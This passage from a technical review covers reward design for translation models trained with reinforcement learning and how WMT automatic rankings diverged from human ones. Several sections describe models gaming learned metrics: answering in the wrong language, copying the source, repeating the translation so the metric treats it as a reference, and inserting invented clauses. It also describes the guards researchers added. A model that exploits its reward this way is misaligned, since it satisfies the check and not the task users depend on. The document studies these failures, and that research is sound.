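Independent rewards then all have the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√*K*, or 0.71 for two rewards. The following invented group shows the effect.

| Output | BLEURT | Readability | GRPO advantage | MO-GRPO advantage |
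|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese translation A | 0.72 | 2.3 | −0.86 | −0.05 |
| Chinese translation B | 0.70 | 2.5 | −0.19 | +0.29 |
| Chinese translation C | 0.68 | 2.4 | −0.63 | −0.22 |
| English paraphrase | 0.50 | 3.2 | +1.68 | −0.01 |

Under GRPO, the English paraphrase is the only output that training makes more probable. Under MO-GRPO, the paraphrase's poor BLEURT score cancels its high readability score, and the second Chinese translation gets the highest advantage. But the paraphrase's advantage is only −0.01, so training barely discourages English. Normalizing balances the two scores but adds no information about the language of the output.

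The results below are for Llama translating into Chinese. A program identified the language of each output, and GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the original model's, considering both accuracy and readability. TRank measures difficulty, so lower values mean easier text.

| Training | Not in Chinese | BLEURT | TRank | Judge's preference over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
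| None | 14.7% | 0.69 | −2.44 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 0.62 | −2.98 | 33.2% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 70.7% | 0.60 | −3.15 | 28.3% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.71 | −2.55 | 71.7% |
| GRPO with a language penalty | 1.2% | 0.70 | | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO with a language penalty | 0.6% | 0.71 | | 74.0% |

GRPO raised the share of outputs in the wrong language by 54 percentage points, but BLEURT fell by only 0.07. If nothing else changed, each additional wrong-language output scored about 0.13 lower on average than it would have in the right language. Dr. GRPO, the variant in the third row, did no better because it still adds the raw scores together.

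The last two rows show results from training with a large penalty for any output that the language-identification program reports is not in Chinese. With this rule, ordinary GRPO did nearly as well as MO-GRPO. The same program applied the penalty and measured the result, so the 1.2 percent figure could be slightly too low, but the judge's preference also rose from 33 to 71.5 percent. A rule like this works only for failures that the developers have already noticed, while normalizing could also help against others if one of the rewards penalizes them.

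The damage depended on the model. For Qwen, GRPO lowered BLEURT from 0.73 to 0.71, but the judge still slightly preferred the trained model. For Sarashina, sampling more translations per source made the imbalance worse. When the number of samples rose from two to six, GRPO's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT fell from 0.67 to 0.64, while MO-GRPO's scores stayed almost constant.

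Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no human evaluation, so the evidence for their fix consists of automatic scores and a language model's preferences. They also point out that equal weights suit only objectives that matter equally, and they suggest adding weights after the normalization. A translator, for example, would usually put accuracy ahead of easy wording.

### A COMET reward and falling BLEU

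*Translation with Thought* reports a less visible failure. In preliminary experiments, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 sentence pairs from ten subject areas, including law, subtitles and web novels. The model had to write out its reasoning before translating. The researchers compared five rewards: BLEU, COMET, CometKiwi, BLEU combined with COMET, and BLEU combined with CometKiwi.

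When a learned metric was the only reward, the learned score rose and BLEU dropped. The paper attributes this to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source, which it says can raise semantic similarity without a faithful translation. It bases this conclusion on the training curves, which are weak evidence because BLEU can also fall when translations improve. In its caption to these curves, the paper states that translation quality improved under every reward.

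The likelihood of each proposed mechanism also depends on which metric was used. The text calls the reward "CometKiwi/COMET", so it is unclear whether it used a reference. Copying is more plausible with CometKiwi, which compares the output only with the source. The 2020 version of COMET severely penalized untranslated copies in Amrhein and Sennrich's tests, although the 2022 version used here may penalize them less. Counting how many source words appear in the outputs would show whether the model was copying, but detecting vagueness would require bilingual readers.

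The remedy was to reward the sum of BLEU and COMET, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The full reward also includes a term for the required format and a penalty for repetition in the reasoning:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + \text{BLEU} + \text{COMET} - \lambda\, r_{\text{rep}}, \qquad r_{\text{rep}} = 1-\frac{\text{distinct 20-token sequences}}{\text{all 20-token sequences}}$$

An output in the wrong format gets −2 in place of the two metric scores. With this reward, BLEU and COMET rose together, so the training worked as intended. Their rise can't show that the translations improved, because both metrics were part of the reward. CometKiwi also rose, but it is closely related to COMET. The repetition penalty had a small effect. Without it, the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi fell from 64.8 to 64.5 and the reasoning grew from 278 to 301 tokens.

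Three professional translators evaluated the finished 14-billion-parameter model on 100 Chinese–English examples in both directions. They preferred it to TowerInstruct, an older translation model of similar size, in 54 percent of comparisons and preferred TowerInstruct in 30 percent. Against the much larger DeepSeek-R1, it won 41 percent and lost 47 percent, which is roughly a tie on a sample this small. Its average automatic score was about a point higher than DeepSeek-R1's, both on the subjects it trained on and on others. This difference between the human and automatic results is consistent with training on BLEU and COMET having inflated the automatic score somewhat, but the comparison is loose because the test sets differ. No human evaluation compared the combined reward with COMET alone.

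Repetition also appeared in the model's reasoning. When the model started reward training without first learning from worked examples, three stock sentences made up about 73 percent of its reasoning for Chinese–English translation. In the most common one, the model said it would identify the key phrases and their meanings and then construct a coherent English sentence. The metrics scored only the final translation, so the repetitive reasoning did not lower the reward. Training the model on about 7,000 worked examples first made its reasoning more varied.

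### Training without references

Liu and colleagues developed WALAR to improve translation between languages for which few human translations exist. The method trains on source-language text alone, so the main part of its reward is the reference-free version of MetricX-24. They applied it to three language models and studied the failures mostly in one, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMAX3.

Several outputs for the same English sentence about gymnastics, including the Chinese translation with an invented clause, show errors that the metric misses. Scores closer to zero are better.

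| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| Korean translation | −2.36 |
| English paraphrase | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation with an invented clause | −2.05 |
| Chinese translation, followed by the same translation again | −2.91 |

xCOMET gave the Korean output 97.9 out of 100. The output is a translation of the source, and the metric takes no input specifying the requested language. Even an exact copy of the source can get a perfect score from such a metric, because the two texts have the same meaning.

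Repeating the translation exploits a different weakness. MetricX and xCOMET can work with or without a reference, and they take all their inputs as a single piece of text. If the output contains the translation twice, the metric can treat the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. In an early experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters repeated the translation in every output, but the larger models did not.

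WALAR adds two guards to the reward. If a language-identification program finds that the output is not in the requested language, the reward is −25, the worst possible MetricX score. Otherwise it is

$$r(x,y)=\text{MetricX}(x,y)+20\,F(x,y'), \qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The second term is the word-matching score described earlier, where *P* is the matched share of the output and *R* is the matched share of the source. To find matches, Liu and colleagues compare word vectors from BGE-M3, a multilingual language model, and keep a pair only if it passes a threshold in both directions. At a weight of 20, a rise of 0.05 in *F* counts as much as removing one minor error.

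The matching term also creates a weakness, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly and the model could raise *F* by leaving some words untranslated. Language identification often misses text that mixes languages, so Liu and colleagues use a second program to find and remove passages in another language. The remaining text is *y*′ in the formula. A complete copy of the source would score well on both MetricX and word matching, so only the language check keeps the model from being rewarded for it.

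The next table shows results as the parts of the reward are added one at a time. SpBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces, which makes it usable for languages written without spaces. The xCOMET scores use references, and any output in the wrong language gets the lowest score. The two metric columns are averages for translation from a set of representative languages.

| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
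|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62.0 | | |

Training on MetricX alone caused the model to collapse. The original model already answered in the wrong language in about one of every 13 outputs. If those cases were spread evenly across source sentences, nearly half of all groups of eight outputs would contain at least one, which would give GRPO many opportunities to reinforce them. The penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 0.01) was active throughout training but did not prevent the collapse.

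The language check corrected the wrong-language outputs, but spBLEU remained below its starting value even though xCOMET rose. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower spBLEU to added content. The output lengths only partly support this explanation, since the outputs were 27 percent longer than the references, while the original model's were 34 percent longer and had a higher spBLEU. Word matching brought the length to within 5 percent of the references and raised spBLEU by almost six points, but lowered xCOMET by 0.6 points.

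Giving the matching term too much weight can also do damage. As the weight rose from 0 to 20, spBLEU on the validation set rose from 12.9 to 19.7, while MetricX scores steadily worsened. At a weight of 25, spBLEU fell to 16.7, and MetricX and xCOMET scores were both worse than at any smaller weight. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because it gave the best spBLEU, reasoning that training on one learned metric can inflate scores on others.

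The share of LLaMAX3's translations into Swahili that were in the correct language, which had been the lowest of any target language, also rose from 83 to nearly 100 percent. The model's average score from Gemini 3 Flash, which judged translations with access to references, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100.

Human annotators compared the WALAR-trained model with the original for two language pairs.

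| Language pair | Prefer WALAR | Equal | Prefer the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The annotators' preferences are good evidence for the complete method in those two pairs. They don't show how much each guard contributed, because annotators did not compare versions with different rewards. The language check needs little support from these preferences, since producing the wrong language 92 percent of the time is clearly a failure. The evidence for word matching comes from spBLEU and length, so it is less certain that word matching is better than the language check alone.

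### What a reference would have caught

A reference in the requested language would expose many of these outputs, but the metric also has to make good use of it.

Copied sources are the easiest errors to catch with BLEU and chrF. An English copy shares almost no words or characters with a Chinese reference, so both metrics give it a score near zero. The same holds for the Korean translation and the English paraphrase. Copies between closely related languages, such as Danish and Norwegian, would overlap more with the reference, so these metrics would penalize them less.

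Learned metrics that use a reference are less dependable at penalizing output in the wrong language. In Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, BLEURT had references but took off only about 0.13 points for an answer in the wrong language, which a second reward could easily outweigh. In their evaluation, Liu and colleagues gave MetricX, xCOMET and Gemini a human reference for every sentence, but still used language identification to assign the lowest score to wrong-language output.

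The translation that supplies its own reference would probably lose its advantage if the metric already had a real one. Invented clauses are harder to rule out. They lower precision and hence BLEU, but chrF with its usual weighting tolerates additions, and a learned metric may treat a plausible extra clause as a small difference. In Wieting and colleagues' Turkish system, repetition persisted despite the use of references, while BLEU and the similarity reward both rose.

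Vague paraphrase is the hardest failure to judge from a reference. BLEU penalizes both vague paraphrase and accurate rewording because they differ from the reference, so adding BLEU to a COMET reward discourages both.

For many of the language pairs in WALAR, references are too scarce to train on. Language identification and word matching provide some of the information a reference would, but not all of it. For example, a wrong year in the translation still matches a year in the source if the two have similar word vectors. Amrhein and Sennrich suspected that learned metrics fail on numbers for much the same reason.

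### Updating the reward model during training

All of these rewards stay fixed while the translation model changes. *RIVAL* (2025), a training method for colloquial subtitles, instead updates the reward model repeatedly, because a reward model trained once on older outputs becomes less reliable as the translation model's style moves away from them.

RIVAL alternates between two steps. It trains the reward model to distinguish strong translations from the current translation model's weaker ones, then trains the translation model to narrow that gap. The reward model also learns to predict scores such as BLEU, which is meant to keep training stable.

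The idea extends the repair that Juraska and colleagues made to MetricX by adding unrelated sentences with the worst possible score to its training data. They had to anticipate the error, but with repeated updates, an output like Yan and colleagues' hotel text would enter the reward model's training data, marked as a weak translation, soon after the system began to produce it. However, the reward model may learn superficial differences between the two sets of translations, such as typical length or punctuation, and reward the translation model for imitating those.

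### Reward design in Tencent's translation models

Companies that release translation models now combine several scores. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that translates among 33 languages. After training on human and synthetic translations, it went through GRPO with a reward in four parts:

- the score from xCOMET-XXL
- a score from a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, prompted to rate the translation
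- the overlap between important terms in the output and in the reference
- a penalty for repeated text

The third part addresses a weakness in the first. Tencent says xCOMET mainly captures overall similarity and may miss critical details such as specialized terms. A word-alignment program extracts the key terms, and the reward increases with the share of them that the output and the reference have in common. Like the separate name score in the SemEval contest, this gives a few important words more influence than they have in a whole-sentence score. This part needs a reference for every training sentence.

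The developers added the repetition penalty because the model tended to produce repetitive output in the later stages of training, which could make the training collapse. This late onset resembles the surge of gross errors that He and colleagues saw with reference-free COMET.

Tencent also trained a second model, Chimera, which combines six candidate translations into a single improved one. Its reward has the same parts as the first model's, except for the terminology score. On a standard multilingual test set, Chimera's xCOMET scores were on average 2.3 percent higher than the first model's, but xCOMET was part of the reward for both models.

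Human experts rated the first model's translations between Chinese and English on a scale of 0 to 4, paying particular attention to passages chosen in advance as error-prone. The table shows those ratings next to automatic scores for a different test set, WMT24++, which covers translation from English into many languages.

| System | xCOMET | CometKiwi | Human rating, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
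| Hunyuan-MT-7B | 0.859 | 0.806 | 3.189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.825 | 0.788 | 3.223 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.811 | 0.784 | 3.219 |
| Seed-X-PPO-7B | 0.739 | 0.730 | 3.068 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.710 | 0.693 | 3.094 |
| Google Translate | 0.580 | 0.545 | 2.344 |

Hunyuan-MT ranked first by a clear margin on both metrics, but third in the expert ratings, very close to the top two. Differences in languages and texts could explain this, as could metric bias, since Tencent trained the model on xCOMET and had used CometKiwi to filter its training data. The human ratings do confirm that the finished model is good for its size. Tencent's ablations cover only the pre-training, so there is no human or metric evaluation of the separate effects of the terminology reward, the language-model judge and the repetition penalty.

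In translation between Mandarin and four minority languages of China (Tibetan, Mongolian, Uyghur and Kazakh), Hunyuan-MT scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on xCOMET (0.608 against 0.581) but lower on CometKiwi (0.416 against 0.542). Either metric may be unreliable for these languages, and the Chinese–English ratings can't show which ranking is right.

The report on *Hy-MT3*, the successor from November 2026, covers evaluation in detail but does not specify a training reward. The main evaluation tool is TransRubric, in which a language model lists a translation's errors by type and severity and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. For most tests, the score is the average from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5.

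By this measure, the largest model omitted or added content in 5.5 percent of its translations of 5,000 samples of real-world text, down from 21.2 percent for its predecessor. The share with mistranslations fell from 56.0 to 31.8 percent. According to *Hy-MT3*, the new model also stopped adding content by continuing the source text on its own. The judges counted these errors, not human readers.

Tencent checked the judges against ten annotators, all students of English, on 651 translations between Chinese and English. Repeated TransRubric scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 across the annotators. This comparison favors the judges because it sets repeated runs of one system against ten different people. Consistent scores also don't show that a judge is accurate, since it could miss the same error every time.

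Accuracy is the more useful test. Translation experts revised the annotators' scores to create a standard, and TransRubric's choice of the better translation matched that standard in 59.9 percent of pairs. Seven of the ten annotators scored lower, and their overall average was 54.7 percent. TransRubric still ranks many pairs incorrectly, and a system optimized for such a judge would have many chances to exploit its mistakes.

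The choice of judge may affect the ranking. On general translation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode had the highest TransRubric average, 94.1, and it was also one of the two judges. When GPT-OSS-120B did the scoring with another prompt, DeepSeek came fourth. The differences under GPT-OSS-120B were small, so this is only suggestive. An effect of the judge would matter even if TransRubric was never used as a reward, because *Hy-MT3* states that the evaluation is meant to guide development, and repeatedly choosing between versions of a model by their score also optimizes for that score, though slowly.

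Human raters did evaluate the finished model for computer games. They recorded wrong-language outputs and damaged formatting tags separately because either error can break a game.

| System | Wrong language | Damaged placeholder | Damaged formatting | Wrong terminology | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters | 0.24% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.38% | 0.08% | 0.19% | 0.54% | 88.7 |
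| GPT-5.5 | 0.58% | 0.15% | 0.46% | 0.27% | 88.6 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 2.81% | 0.42% | 1.38% | 1.15% | 83.4 |

Tencent had trained Hy-MT3 on game text and developed the test with a game studio, which probably helped the model. Even so, the human ratings show that wrong-language output had become rare in the best systems but had not disappeared. At a rate of 0.24 percent, a game with 100,000 lines of text would contain about 240 lines in the wrong language.

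## Automatic and human rankings in the WMT competitions, 2024 to 2026

At WMT 2025, a translation system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model came first on automatic metrics in 15 of the 16 language pairs that human raters also judged. The raters gave it the highest score of any machine system in only one pair. The 2024 leader on metrics also ranked lower with human raters, though the drop was smaller.

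WMT's general translation task is a yearly competition in which teams translate the same new texts. The organizers commission human translations as references and add output from commercial language models and online translation services. There were 28 participating teams in 2024 and 36 in 2025.

### How WMT computes the two rankings

Human raters cannot judge every submitted system in every language, so the organizers first compute an automatic ranking, AutoRank, and use it to choose which systems the raters will see. The other systems keep their AutoRank position as their official result.

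In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) combined the reference-based metric MetricX-23 with the reference-free metric CometKiwi. They rescaled each metric so that the best system got 1 and the worst got *N*, the number of systems, and averaged the two values.

For 2025, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used five scores. Three came from MetricX-24, xCOMET and CometKiwi. The other two came from GEMBA-ESA, a prompt that asks a language model to rate a translation without a reference, which they ran with GPT-4.1 and Command A. They also changed the scaling, because one extremely bad system could squeeze all the others into a narrow band. A system with average score *x* on a metric now gets

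$$z = \frac{x-\text{median}}{\text{maximum}-\text{25th percentile}}$$

where the median, maximum and percentile are over all systems. They average *z* over the metrics and convert the result to the scale from 1 to *N*. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody has established that learned metrics work, they used only chrF++.

The WMT25 organizers released the automatic ranking before the human one. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that choose among several candidate translations, by MBR decoding or by reranking with a reference-free metric. They had included language-model judges to reduce this bias, but some teams had already used one such judge, GEMBA, as a reward.

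Most of the human scores come from *Error Span Annotation* (ESA). Raters highlight each error in a translation, mark it as minor or major, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. If a translation renders "rejected" as "approved", a rater might mark the word as a major error and give the passage 30. In MQM, the points for the errors add up to the score. ESA raters choose the score themselves, but marking the errors first should make it more reliable than a score given without that step. WMT used MQM instead of ESA for two language pairs each year.

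The organizers compare two systems' scores passage by passage with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide whether one beat the other. They then group the systems into clusters, so that every system in a higher cluster is significantly better than every system in a lower one. A cluster can still contain systems of clearly different quality if the systems ranked between them are too close to separate.

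In 2024, ESA separated 114 systems into 59 clusters. The previous year's protocol had separated the same number of systems into only 37 clusters, with almost twice as many ratings per system. Kocmi and colleagues do not credit ESA with all of the improvement, because they had also made many other changes.

### 2024: Unbabel's Tower

Unbabel, the company that developed COMET, entered a 70-billion-parameter model called Unbabel-Tower70B. Its AutoRank was 1.0 in all 11 language pairs. AutoRank was then the average of two rescaled metrics, so Tower must have led on both or come within rounding error of the lead.

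The next table shows the nine pairs with ESA scores. Places count machine systems only.

| Language pair | Tower, human score | Best other system, human score | Tower's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 91.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 91.2 | 1 |
| English–Chinese | 89.6 | GPT-4, 89.6 | 2 |
| English–Hindi | 90.5 | TranssionMT, 91.3 | 2 |
| English–Ukrainian | 89.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 90.5 | 2 |
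| Czech–Ukrainian | 92.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.0 | 3 |
| English–Russian | 88.1 | Dubformer, 89.1 | 3 |
| English–Icelandic | 80.2 | Dubformer, 84.3 | 3 |
| English–Spanish | 88.9 | Dubformer, 93.4 | 5 |
| English–Japanese | 89.7 | ONLINE-B, 91.1 | 6 |

In the two language pairs with MQM ratings, Tower tied for third in English–German, with an error score of 1.9 against GPT-4's 1.6, and came fourth in Japanese–Chinese, with 1.9 against Claude's 1.4.

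Tower led both the automatic and human rankings in English–Czech, where it was significantly better than every other machine system. In English–Chinese, Tower and GPT-4 had the same average to one decimal place, but GPT-4 was significantly better. The organizers call every system in the top cluster a winner, so they count Tower as a winner in eight pairs, including English–Japanese, where five machine systems had higher averages. Tower was therefore a very good system, though its metric scores overstated its quality by a few points at most.

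Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difference to MBR decoding with COMET. Pombal and colleagues, several of whom worked at Unbabel, confirm that the submission used COMET in this way. AutoRank included the related metric CometKiwi but not COMET itself. MetricX, which Google developed using a different underlying language model, also ranked Tower at or near the top everywhere. That fits the experiments with Gemini, in which decoding with one learned metric raised scores on other learned metrics without improving human ratings.

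CUNI-GA, a system from Charles University, had the fourth-best AutoRank in English–Czech among the systems that people judged, but came twelfth in the human ranking.

### 2025: Shy-hunyuan-MT

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a Hunyuan-based system with 7 billion parameters, led AutoRank in every language pair below and in the two pairs with MQM ratings.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Best other system, human score | Its place |
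|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | Algharb, 88.4 | 2 |
| English–Czech | 87.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7 | 2 |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4 | 2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 91.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92.9 | 3 |
| English–Serbian | 92.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.2 | 3 |
| English–Italian | 78.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79.4 | 4 |
| English–Ukrainian | 88.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.3 | 4 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 | 4 |
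| Czech–German | 87.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.7 | 5 |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 | 5 |
| English–Maasai | 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.8 | 5 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 | 7 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | 12 |

Under MQM, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the lowest error score of any machine system in English–Korean (2.5 against Gemini's 2.7, not a significant difference) and came fourth in Japanese–Chinese (6.1 against 4.4). English–Korean is therefore the only pair where it led both the automatic and human rankings. Gemini led both in English–Bhojpuri, where AutoRank used only chrF++.

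Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training signal explains the difference. The model's rewards had included xCOMET scores and GEMBA ratings from DeepSeek-V3, and AutoRank used a smaller version of xCOMET and the GEMBA method with other judges. The model was still the best system in its category (open models with at most 20 billion parameters) in ten language pairs.

Systems that used metrics did not always place lower in the human ranking than on AutoRank. Algharb used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, and it rose from fourth on AutoRank to first in the human ranking for English–Chinese.

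The effect is easier to see when two systems share a base model. The organizers tested both Cohere's ordinary Command A and CommandA-WMT, a version tuned for translation with preference training and run with MBR decoding. Lower AutoRank values are better.

| Language pair | AutoRank: Command A | AutoRank: CommandA-WMT | Human score: Command A | Human score: CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
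| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all six pairs. The human score improved in four, fell slightly but significantly in Czech–German, and fell by more than half in Egyptian Arabic. The tuning changed several things at once, so these figures do not isolate the effect of MBR decoding, but they do show that AutoRank can improve greatly even when the human score falls sharply.

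### Other reasons for the rankings to differ

The 2025 test set was harder than earlier ones. For news, speech and social media, the organizers used a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, and kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality. A harder test lowers scores and can widen the gaps between systems. But every system translated the same texts, and WMT did not yet select texts this way in 2024, when Tower placed lower in the human ranking than in the automatic one.

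Long input is a more serious possibility. The metrics scored passages of about 100 words, although researchers have mostly validated them on single sentences. They also scored each passage without the rest of the document, which the raters could see. Gemini translated 95 percent of its material as whole documents, so raters may have rewarded consistency between passages that AutoRank could not measure.

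The raters also saw only half of the test set. The organizers chose the passages on which the systems' translations differed most, since near-identical translations give little evidence of which system is better. In the speech texts, a system that used the audio to correct a transcription error could lose points on AutoRank, because the metrics compared its output with the faulty transcript.

The separate scores behind AutoRank, which Kocmi and colleagues published with the preliminary ranking, help to test these explanations. The next table shows four systems for English–Czech. Laniqo has 9 billion parameters, and its developers used MBR decoding and quality estimation.

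| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | Judge: Command A | Judge: GPT-4.1 | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Claude 4 | 0.606 | 0.522 | −7.9 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

All three learned metrics rated Laniqo above Claude 4, and two rated it above Gemini. The human raters put it 13.5 points below Claude, and both language-model judges also ranked it below Claude. The judges and the learned metrics scored the same passages, over the whole test set and without the surrounding document, so document context and the choice of passages can't explain why the learned metrics overrated Laniqo. Metric bias from Laniqo's decoding method is the more likely cause, although the judges may be better at recognizing bad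 Czech.

The judges were sometimes wrong too. In English–Estonian, Command A, which does not officially support Estonian, rated Shy-hunyuan-MT almost five points above Gemini, while the human raters put it 8.5 points below.

In Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and reference-free metrics usually have no input that specifies the dialect. Systems with no known metric optimization also failed, including ONLINE-B, an online translation service that scored 1.7, and AyaExpanse-8B, a small general model that scored 2.0. Shy-hunyuan-MT's score of 3.2 is therefore good evidence that the metrics miss dialect errors, but weak evidence that optimization caused them.

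The two versions of Command A suggest that optimization can raise a model's metric scores while making its translations worse. In Egyptian Arabic, all three learned metrics rated the tuned version higher than the original, as did Command A when used as the judge. Human raters and GPT-4.1 rated the original higher. If learned metrics give higher scores to standard Arabic than to Egyptian, choosing translations by metric would gradually remove the dialect from the output, but nobody has tested this.

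The Maasai result shows almost nothing about overoptimization. Even the human translation scored only 9.6 out of 100, and Shy-hunyuan-MT had led AutoRank for Maasai on chrF++, which was not among the system's reported rewards.

Human scores also contain errors. When Kocmi and colleagues had all the raters for a language score the same control passages, the correlation between raters ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. It was 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese.

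For Serbian, some raters seem to have marked whole passages as wrong for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. When a researcher with translation experience rescored 40 documents, Claude 4 fell from 85.9 to 63.2, while Shy-hunyuan-MT barely changed (86.4 to 85.8) and moved from third to second among the machine systems. Differences of one or two places near the top may therefore depend on who does the rating, but the drops of 8 points in Estonian and 14 in Icelandic are much less likely to.

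### Correcting a metric that helped choose the output

After Tower ranked lower in the 2024 human evaluation than in the automatic one, Pombal and colleagues looked for a way to make automatic scores usable even when a metric had influenced the system. They call this influence direct when the metric is used to choose among finished translations, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it is used in training, for example to select the data.

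To study the indirect kind, they trained copies of a small Gemma model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for their high scores on one reference-free metric. For English–Chinese, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX each scored highest for the model trained on data selected with that same metric. The filtering also seems to have improved the translations, since selecting with CometKiwi raised BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2 as well as CometKiwi from 67.8 to 73.0, whereas BLEU and chrF fell after MBR decoding with a learned metric.

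Tower's WMT24 output showed a distortion in the relationship between COMET and human scores for single English–Chinese translations when compared with the output of four systems that had not used COMET. If a translation was selected using COMET, a higher COMET score is weaker evidence that it is better than another translation.

Their correction, which they call MINTADJUST, replaces the COMET score of a selected translation with a prediction from its scores on other metrics.

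Suppose unselected translations with a chrF of 40 and a MetricX score of −2 usually get 86 from COMET. If an MBR output with the same two scores gets 88, MINTADJUST replaces the 88 with about 86. This requires no human ratings. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 small decision trees. It is trained on Tower's own greedy translations and uses chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX as inputs.

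To test it, they used *soft pairwise accuracy*, which checks whether a metric ranks pairs of systems as people do and with similar confidence:

$$\text{SPA} = \text{average over system pairs of } \left(1-\left|p_{\text{human}}-p_{\text{metric}}\right|\right)$$

The two *p*-values come from tests of whether one system beats the other, one using human scores and one using the metric's scores. If the values are 0.03 and 0.60, the pair contributes 0.43. For single translations, the measure is how often the metric and the raters gave the higher score to the same translation. All results below compare Tower with another system, and the "strongest" columns cover only its comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

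| Score | Systems: all | Systems: strongest | Single translations: all | Single translations: strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 | 0.455 | 0.433 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 | 0.487 | 0.439 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 | 0.496 | 0.446 |
| AutoRank | 0.820 | 0.648 | | |
| AutoRank, scaled per translation | 0.819 | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.451 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 | 0.496 | 0.455 |

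When raters gave two translations the same score, a metric was counted as correct only if it also gave them exactly the same score, so an accuracy below 0.5 for single translations does not mean the metric did worse than guessing.

The improvements are very small, and a rise from 0.678 to 0.685 could easily be chance because the 11 language pairs provide only 32 comparisons between Tower and the three strongest systems. AutoRank, which here combines the same four metrics that MINTADJUST uses as inputs, ranked the systems no better than COMET alone.

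The choice of inputs mattered more. MINTADJUST scored highest, at 0.866, when its inputs were all reference-based metrics. Averaging those metrics, scaled per translation, gave 0.846, so about half of the gain over COMET came without any correction. Pombal and colleagues also tried about 30 combinations on the same data, so the highest score will be somewhat inflated.

### 2026: human evaluation of every system

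WMT responded by giving metrics less influence over the competition. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced in March that people would judge every system, with no preselection by automatic metrics. The organizers' findings paper, *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, is named after the new procedure.

"Contrastive" means that raters see several translations of the same passage at once, so a strict rater is equally strict with all of them. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes this method. "Dynamic" refers to the sampling. WMT explained to participants that raters see fewer and fewer translations from the weaker systems as the evaluation proceeds.

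In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), some of whom organize WMT, developed the theory of how to divide ratings among systems. One of their methods picks the next system to rate with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With 20 systems, the leader gets about 28 percent of the ratings, the tenth system 2.8 percent and the last 1.4 percent, instead of 5 percent each. They proved that this allocation is the best one if mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most and all systems' scores are equally noisy.

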